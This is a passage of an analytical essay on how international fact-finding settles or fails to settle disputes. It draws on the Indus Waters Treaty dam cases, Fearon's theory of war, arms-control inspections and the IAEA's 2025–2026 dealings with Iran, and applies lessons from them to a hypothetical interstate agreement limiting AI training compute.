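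Lafitte interpreted the treaty himself. He held that the general rules for reading treaties allowed him to rely on the current state of the art in dam building, and he used a register of about 13,000 dams to judge whether Baglihar needed gates. He also accepted India's large outlets low in the dam as a modern way to remove the silt that shortens a reservoir's life. Pakistan worries that such outlets also let India empty and refill a reservoir. India predicted in a statement that this part of the decision would "deeply influence all future interpretations" of the treaty, although Lafitte's task concerned only one plant.

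Both governments claimed to have won. India's water minister called the result "win-win" and his Pakistani counterpart, Liaquat Ali Jatoi, called it a victory (Choudhary, *Baglihar And Other Chestnuts*, 2007). Jatoi told reporters that the expert had found that the design violated the treaty, and he urged India to respect the binding verdict (Business Recorder, *Baglihar dam design violates treaty*, 2007). His claim had some basis, because India had to change three features, but it kept the gates, the low outlets and most of the storage. In a cable that Dawn later published, American diplomats concluded that India was now clear to go ahead with other projects on Pakistan's rivers, and India did use the ruling that way.

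### Kishenganga and Ratle

Another disagreement was already under way, over a plant that India planned on the Kishenganga, a tributary of the Jhelum. India had told Pakistan about the plan in 1994. By 2008 the two commissioners were discussing six questions about the plant, and they made progress on one. In 2009 Pakistan's commissioner said that three of the other five concerned the design and should go to an expert, and that the remaining two were legal. The legal questions were whether India could divert the river into another tributary and whether it could lower a reservoir below its "dead storage" level except in an emergency.

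India declined to help appoint an expert, saying the two sides could still resolve the matter themselves. Pakistan took the legal questions to a court of arbitration in 2010, and India took part. In 2013 the court allowed the diversion as long as India left a minimum flow in the river, but ruled against lowering the reservoir. The sorting had worked fairly well so far, although the three design questions were still unanswered.

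The two governments interpreted the two rulings differently. Pakistan read the court's award as rejecting Lafitte's reliance on best practice and confining his decision to Baglihar. India's commissioner accepted that Lafitte had ruled on one plant but thought his pondage method could guide others. India used the method for Kishenganga and Ratle, a much larger plant on the Chenab with a 133-metre-high dam.

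In July 2015 Pakistan asked for an expert to examine both plants, and India called the request premature. In February 2016 Pakistan withdrew the request and announced that it would ask for a court instead, because the disagreement had become largely legal and India was planning more plants. India's commissioner accused Pakistan of taking technical issues to court "in camouflage of legal ones". On 11 August the commissioner's successor gave notice that India would itself ask for an expert. Pakistan filed for arbitration eight days later.

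Each government now preferred the body that had served it better before. They also wanted rulings of different scope. An expert's decision would apply to the two plants, while Pakistan hoped a court's award would govern every later plant on the western rivers.

The World Bank had to make appointments to both bodies and had no authority to choose between them. In December 2016 it paused both processes because it feared contradictory rulings and hoped the governments would settle the matter. They did not, and the pause lasted more than five years. Pakistan had been warning since 2015 that continued construction would leave it with a fait accompli. India brought Kishenganga into service in March 2018, before anyone had ruled on its design.

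On 13 October 2022 the Bank appointed the engineer Michel Lino as Neutral Expert and the law professor Sean Murphy as chairman of the court. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague provides the secretariat for both but, despite its name, decides neither case. India argued that Lino's appointment barred the court from proceeding. The Bank's general counsel replied that it was not the Bank's role to decide that question.

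### Two bodies, both competent

Each body then ruled that it was competent. The court ruled in July 2023 without India, which considered it illegally constituted and refused to appear. The court found nothing in the treaty that expressly prohibited two bodies from working at once. To avoid a clash, it planned to decide first how to read the design criteria in general, such as what may be taken into account in calculating pondage. Lino could then apply the criteria to the two plants. Pakistan had proposed its own division of competence in February 2023, according to the glossary of an award from the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

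Before Lino, Pakistan argued that an engineer was not qualified to settle questions about the treaty's meaning that would affect many plants. India argued that everything it had referred was on the list. Lino agreed with India in January 2025, more than eight years after India asked the Bank for an expert. He acknowledged that the case involved questions of interpretation but considered them incidental to whether the designs complied. He also remarked that Pakistan had for many years classified the issues much as he did.

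The neutral expert conceded that a court might be better suited to some of the incidental questions. Pakistan asked him, as an alternative, to wait for the court's answers. He refused, partly because he had to work reasonably quickly and partly because India would not recognise the court's award. The second reason is sensible, but it also means that a government can weaken one body's claim to go first by boycotting that body.

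India let Lino visit its plants in 2024, whereas the court could see only a Pakistani plant. India then asked for changes to the photographs and video of the visit, citing national security. Pakistan objected that the requests had gone well beyond the original concern. Lino allowed India's final proposed changes to the photographs and noted Pakistan's reservations.

### After the Pahalgam attack

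In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan* reported that India accused Pakistan of supporting terrorism and placed the treaty "in abeyance" until that support ended "credibly and irrevocably". Pakistan denied involvement and offered to join an independent investigation. The two countries fought for four days in May. Khaleej Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) reported that India also began work to increase the capacity of two reservoirs in Kashmir, which observers saw as its first tangible step outside the treaty.

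In mid-2025 India withdrew from the expert's proceedings too, although it had started them and had just won the argument about competence. Both the expert and the court continued their work.

| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | India's announcement did not limit the court's competence |
| August 2025 | How to read the design criteria in general |
| May 2026 | How to calculate maximum pondage |
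| August 2026 | The treaty remains in force, and India must limit work at Ratle |

In August 2025 the court held that plants must follow the treaty's provisions rather than India's preferred "best practices", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights*. A release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration explains that India must first try to design a plant without a gated spillway. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the approach India had welcomed at Baglihar. The pondage award, announced in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), reopened the issue on which Lafitte's choice of method had mattered most. Pakistan's government took the award to mean that India could no longer inflate the pondage figure through artificial assumptions, according to Dawn's *Pakistan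 hails PCA's decision in IWT proceedings*. India rejected that award as well.

On 31 August 2026 the court ruled unanimously that neither country can suspend the treaty alone. It held that even if India's accusations about terrorism were true, the alleged conduct would not be a material breach of an agreement about water. The court also prohibited India from pouring concrete above certain levels in Ratle's dam wall and intake until 90 days after Lino's final decision. Hindustan Times' *Muddied legal waters of the Indus Treaty* pointed out that the order does not halt the whole project and that the court declined two other measures Pakistan wanted. India's foreign ministry replied that the court's pronouncements would have "no effect" on its projects.

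Lino has continued with Pakistan alone. Pakistan submitted its reply to India's case in August 2025, and India stayed away from the meeting that November where both were to present their arguments. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Terms of Reference for Modelling Specialists* (2026) explains how he is trying to make up for India's absence. Four engineers from the French firm ISL are to model how silt moves in the Chenab and how water would flow around Ratle's intake, and to calculate how much silt has settled at Kishenganga. They run calculations on his instructions and leave the evaluation to him. Both governments are to receive the models, the data and the instructions.

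Pakistan accepted that the engineers were independent, although Lino's technical assistant is a senior manager at ISL. India did not comment. The models may help Lino test the competing claims, but he cannot learn from them how India would have answered Pakistan's evidence.

His decision is due in July 2027. There is no public sign that India has returned to either body, so as 2026 ends, the court considers the treaty in force and India considers it in abeyance.

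### Whether the procedure failed before the attack

The treaty's defenders can argue that the narrow procedure worked until an unrelated conflict disrupted it. The Baglihar case supports this argument, because each government accepted a binding decision that went partly against it. The timing of India's withdrawal also supports it, because India left Lino's proceedings within months of his ruling in its favour and so is unlikely to have left out of dissatisfaction with him. India gave terrorism as its reason for suspending the treaty.

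But this doesn't explain why no expert or court ruled on the design of either plant between Pakistan's request in 2015 and the attack in 2025. One of the plants went into service during that time. India refused to appear before the court from the beginning, and in January 2023 it formally demanded changes to the treaty, complaining that Pakistan had started a parallel process. By then the choice of forum was part of the conflict, because it would determine whether Lafitte's approach or the 2013 court's governed future dams.

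The second reading is therefore better supported, though the attack also mattered. Without it, Lino would probably have ruled with both governments taking part, and India would have found it awkward to reject a decision it had requested. Pakistan would still have had a court's interpretation of the same criteria, an interpretation India refused to recognise.

The two readings lead to different advice on who should classify a question as technical. If only the outside conflict was to blame, a treaty can leave that decision to the expert, as the Indus treaty does once a case reaches him. Its drafters would do better to prepare for a party leaving, with rules for continuing in its absence and data collected beforehand. If the choice of forum was also a cause, the expert's power to classify is not enough, because the other side can go directly to a court that also rules on its own competence.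 One person or body would need the power to classify the question for both the expert and the court, within a short deadline and before either begins work.

The simplest rule would send every such case to the expert first, which is roughly how India reads the existing treaty. But an expert who classifies a question as technical also gains the power to interpret its words, as Lafitte did with pondage, and the side that expects an unfavorable interpretation will resist. A drafter could lower the stakes by having the expert calculate the result under each side's reading and letting the court choose between the readings. Lafitte would then have reported one pondage figure for generating constant power and another for following demand. The engineers in the dispute between A and B could report 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without the later rounds of training and 1.2 × 10²⁶ with them.

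This would take longer than a single decision, and at Kishenganga the delay favoured the country that was building. An AI company could finish a training run in far less time than the World Bank's pause lasted. Whoever classifies the question should therefore have the power to order a temporary halt from the day the complaint arrives.

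## How far a finding of fact can settle a wider dispute

India and Pakistan agree on how high India's dam at Ratle will be, but they disagree about what their treaty allows, who should interpret it and whether it still applies. Better measurements would not settle those questions. Other disputes do end once both sides know the facts, and research on why states fight helps to predict which disputes a finding can end.

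### Missing facts and doubtful promises

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments fight when war harms both sides and they should always prefer some peaceful settlement. He gave two main reasons why they may fail to reach one. First, each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and may gain by misrepresenting them. Second, the governments may face a commitment problem, in which both would prefer a particular settlement to war but expect one of them to break it later.

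Suppose A and B share something worth 100 a year. A war would give all of it to the winner and cost each side the equivalent of 10 a year. If A has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 50 a year from fighting and B can expect 30. Both would do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70. But if A and B each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Neither can rely on what the other says about its chances, because each would gain by exaggerating them. A trusted outsider who established the real odds could make a settlement possible.

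Now suppose that both know the odds, but B is about to finish an AI model that would cut A's chance of winning to 30%. B could then insist on at least 60 a year, which would leave A with at most 40. A can expect 50 if it fights now. B may promise not to reduce A's share, but nobody could enforce that promise once B had the model. Fearon explains preventive war as this kind of commitment problem. An inspector who confirms that B's model is nearly finished does not solve this problem, and may convince A to attack sooner.

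*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It concludes that both problems, but especially commitment, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. The conclusion depends on how much governments believe a model would shift the balance of power. If B's model cut A's chances of winning a war only from 60% to 55%, A could still get up to 65 a year and would have no reason to fight.

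Facts also don't determine how A and B should divide their gains. Any share for A between 50 and 70 would avoid a war, and an inspector has no basis for choosing among them. Fearon considered whether some issues cannot be divided, but thought this mattered less because governments can usually link issues or compensate each other. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible issues are really commitment problems.

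Fact-finding can still help with some commitment problems if it starts early enough. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models two states, one of which can secretly arm while the other watches. If the watching state would quickly detect cheating and withdraw the benefits of the deal, the other state's promise not to arm becomes believable. In the model, the two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, however tempting it was to cheat. For A and B, regular checks during training would therefore be more useful than an inquiry after B had finished its model.

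### What else an inspector sees

Inspections usually reveal more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also sees how the base is defended. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The inspecting state has to see enough to detect cheating, but the inspected state cannot let it learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and both sides lose an agreement they would have preferred.

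In Coe and Vaynman's leading example, Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A fact-finding body that infers guilt whenever a host refuses access could make the same mistake.

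A narrow mandate can ease the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that gets whatever access it needs but tells the other side only whether the inspected state complied. Negotiators of the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles agreed on a partial version of this. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections but then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms, and the two sides eventually agreed on more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

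The arrangement works only if both sides trust the third party. A may suspect it of not reporting violations, and B may suspect that A's spies have penetrated it, as reportedly happened with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Inspectors also learn the location of what they inspect, even when they report only one word. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that rely on AI chips to refuse to let an adversary learn where all the chips are. They suggest monitoring devices that check what the chips do without revealing where the chips are, and advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible.

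A narrow mandate cannot protect a state's secret if the finding itself would reveal it. Between the world wars, Britain opposed arms inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". B could be in a similar position if A is cautious towards it because A overestimates B's AI programme. A truthful report that B has trained nothing near the limit would clear B of cheating, but A would also learn that B is weaker than it seemed. Privacy-preserving computation would protect B's code but would not hide this weakness.

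### What a positive finding is worth

Even a trusted body makes mistakes, and a positive result can be weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that 5% of training runs like B's break the agreement. The inspectors' test detects 90% of violations and gives a false alarm for 5% of lawful runs. Out of 2,000 runs, 100 would be violations and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 1,900 lawful runs. The chance that a flagged run is a violation is therefore:

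90 ÷ (90 + 95) ≈ 49%

A second positive result, from an independent test with the same error rates, raises the chance to about 94%, while a negative one lowers it to 9%. These figures also depend on how suspicious a government was to begin with.

| Test results | Starting suspicion 1% | 5% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 15% | 49% | 89% |
| One positive, one negative | 2% | 9% | 45% |
| Two positives | 77% | 94% | 99% |

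After one positive test, a government that already distrusted B would be fairly sure B was guilty, while a friendly one could still think B innocent. Neither would be misreading the evidence. A second positive test would bring their views much closer together.

But the tests must be independent. Two teams that work from the same falsified log, or apply the same wrong assumption about utilisation, will tend to make the same mistake. If a lawful run that produced a false positive on the first test had a 50% chance of producing one on the second, two positives would raise the 5% suspicion only to about 63%. A body should therefore base its second test on different evidence, such as power records if the first used training logs, instead of repeating the first test with new staff.

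The parties also have to agree on a standard of proof, which is how much evidence the body needs to find a violation. If one positive test is enough, the body catches 90 of the 100 violations but wrongly flags 95 lawful runs. If it requires two positive tests, it catches only 81 violations but wrongly flags about five lawful runs. A, as the likely accuser, will want the lower standard, and B will want the higher one. B would want it whether or not it intended to cheat, so its preference is little evidence of its intentions.

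The right standard of proof depends on what action follows from the finding. If punishing an honest party is as harmful as letting a violator go, a government should act once the chance of a violation exceeds 50%. One positive test leaves the chance just below that. If the punishment is a military strike, the threshold rises to 90% when a mistaken strike would do nine times as much harm as letting a violator go, and falls to 10% when letting a violator go would do nine times as much harm as a mistaken strike. The more likely people think it is that a prohibited model would kill everyone, the more false alarms they will accept. A treaty could narrow the disagreement over standards by setting several, so that one positive test permits further inspection and a temporary halt, while sanctions require two.

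No treaty can eliminate error. When US Secretary of State George Shultz defended the 1987 missile treaty before the Senate, he conceded that "absolute, 100 percent verification" was impossible. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. The 90% and 5% used here are assumptions. Inspectors would need to run trials at real data centres, with operators trying to deceive them, before A and B could agree on such figures.

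### Iran in June 2025

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspectors and the Director General report what they have established, and a Board of 35 governments decides whether it amounts to non-compliance. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

The Director General had reported on 31 May that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places. These places had been part of a secret, organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. He could not say whether the material was still outside the agency's control, and he could not give an assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

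On 12 June, the IAEA's Board found in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance with its inspection agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. This is weaker than finding that Iran had diverted some, though the two are easy to confuse. Such cases are hard to settle because, as Harack and colleagues explain, a state can show that something exists by producing it, but needs a great deal of evidence to show that something does not exist.

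Nineteen governments voted for the resolution, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and 11 governments abstained. DW reported that Iran called it a "political resolution" and announced a new enrichment site. Iran had some grounds for calling it political, since the United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the text, but that does not make the inspectors' findings wrong.

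Israel's attacks began on 13 June, were later joined by the United States, and lasted until 24 June. Israel's government said it was acting to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Iran denies seeking one, and its officials accused the IAEA of giving Israel a pretext.

The timing alone does not show that the vote caused the attack. Air strikes on this scale take far longer than a day to prepare, so Israel must have been planning them before the Board met. The resolution supported a diplomatic solution, including talks between the United States and Iran. The next round of talks was due in Oman on 15 June, according to the Albanian news site Alfapress. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend in public, or affected its date, but Israel would probably have attacked without it.

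Fearon's distinction helps explain why the inspectors' work did so little to calm the dispute. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began (Libnanews' *Iran: IAEA calls for return of inspections* (2026)). Iran had declared this material, but Israel feared what Iran might do with it later. More accurate figures could not have removed that fear, and a larger figure would have increased it.

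The attacks then ended most of the fact-finding. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report, which has the same title as the resolution, the agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The agency lost access to every nuclear facility it monitored except the Bushehr power plant. Under its own standards, it should have been checking the highly enriched uranium every month.

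The security risks of inspection had also become much more serious for Iran. On the first day of the attacks, its foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. The Director General replied, correctly, that Iran was obliged to declare any material it moved, but a declaration would have told inspectors where to find material that Israel might bomb. In August 2025 Iran also complained that two inspectors had taken pages describing the inside of its Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna in May, and it withdrew its approval of the two inspectors. The agency regretted the mistake, but it had already returned the pages and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security.

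The same month, Iran proposed that the agency request inspections of undamaged sites case by case, and that the two sides negotiate access to damaged sites after Iran reported on their condition. The agency offered to adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns but insisted that Iran could not suspend its obligations. After another critical resolution that November, Iran cancelled an agreement on how to resume inspections, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026, bringing further strikes on nuclear sites (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

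The Board passed its next resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), in June by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. In it, the Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance in a year. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites* that the Board referred the case to the UN Security Council in September.

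The two sides still disagree about who is to blame for the lost access. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The attacks clearly interrupted the inspections, and Iran's law and later decisions have helped to keep the inspectors out.

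Something similar could happen under an AI agreement. If A bombed B's data centre after a positive finding, B would have good reason to expel the inspectors and hide its remaining chips. The parties could agree to take no military action while inspectors had access, but that promise would not bind outsiders. Israel, for example, has never joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty under which the IAEA was inspecting Iran. The MIRI draft's permission for protective action would make the problem worse, because any government that admitted inspectors would also be helping a potential attacker choose targets.

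### The interests behind an AI dispute

A and B would bring several conflicts to the same inquiry, and a finding would help with some much more than others.

| Interest | What a finding could settle | What would remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Whether B is training a prohibited model | What B will do with the lawful models it has |
| Commercial secrets | Whether a run stayed within the limit | Whether inspectors can keep what they see confidential |
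| Export controls | How many chips a site has | Whether A should let B buy more |
| Access to chips | Whether each side kept to its share | Whether the shares are fair |

A narrow mandate is most useful for protecting commercial secrets, because a company can demonstrate compliance without revealing its methods to a rival. This protection must be strong because the same data centre may train a model, serve paying customers and work for the armed forces. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states may want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. Harack and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification procedure partly because inspectors would have had to collect trade secrets from civilian companies.

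Export controls could give a country a reason to hide chips even if it isn't using them for anything the AI agreement prohibits. Suppose A restricts sales of advanced chips to B, and B's companies have smuggled some in. If B declares all its chips, as the agreement requires, the serial numbers could help A find the smugglers, so B would have a reason to hide the smuggled chips. Inspectors who found them would report an undeclared site, and A might conclude that B was training a secret model. The mandate could prohibit inspectors from passing on serial numbers, or A could promise not to pursue the sellers of any chip that B declared. B would have to believe that promise, which is another commitment problem.

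Disputes over unequal access to chips are mainly about how to divide gains. If state A has a million advanced chips and state B has 100,000, a common limit on training would still let A run about ten times as many copies of the same model. A fact-finding body could correctly report that both had complied, and B could still consider the agreement unfair. B might ask A for chips in return for accepting the limit. Harack and colleagues think such transfers depend mainly on whether the receiving state can show that it is not using the chips against the sender. Inspectors could help by checking what the transferred chips compute, but A would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

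### Are narrow mandates worth having?

The best argument for a narrow mandate is that governments may accept one when they would refuse anything broader. The 1987 missile treaty supports this because talks on far-reaching inspections had stalled, and more limited inspections made agreement possible. Coe and Vaynman also report that Soviet leaders came to see their own military's objections as largely bureaucratic, so the limited inspections were not the only reason for the agreement. Syria's government also accepted a mission that could not assign blame.

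A single question should also be quicker to answer, provided that the investigators have access and agreed methods before they start. The answer also gives the losing side less to attack. Critics of a compute estimate have to find a fault in the measurement or the counting rule, while critics of a broad report can also object to its choice of topics, legal reasoning and recommendations. Narrow findings can still be disputed, as the Reagan administration did with nuclear yields for years.

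The argument against expecting a finding of fact to settle a wider dispute is that the real dispute moves to a part of the process that the mandate does not control. The best evidence is the Indus case, where Lafitte's figure for water storage depended mostly on how he defined storage, and the two governments later disagreed about which body would hear the next case. Under an AI agreement, the equivalent disputes would be about which rounds of training count and who appoints the engineers.

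The parties may also dispute what should follow from a finding. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington "typically is loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. It also doubts that hostile states will limit the weapons they most need. If NIPP is right, an accurate finding may lead to no action. But the United States has sometimes done the opposite, as when Reagan, against the advice of his own specialists, accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the test limit. In Iran's case, military action came before the Board had decided when to report to the Security Council. Governments may therefore do too little or too much in response to a finding, however accurate it is.

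These objections are strongest when one side no longer wants the agreement. If A and B are each willing to comply as long as the other does, a narrow body can give them the information they need, even if it leaves export controls and chip shares to other talks. They should still agree beforehand on the counting rule, the method of appointment, the standard of proof and the first steps after a positive finding. This slows the negotiation and loses some of the advantage of a narrow mandate, but it would be harder still to agree on these points after A had accused B.
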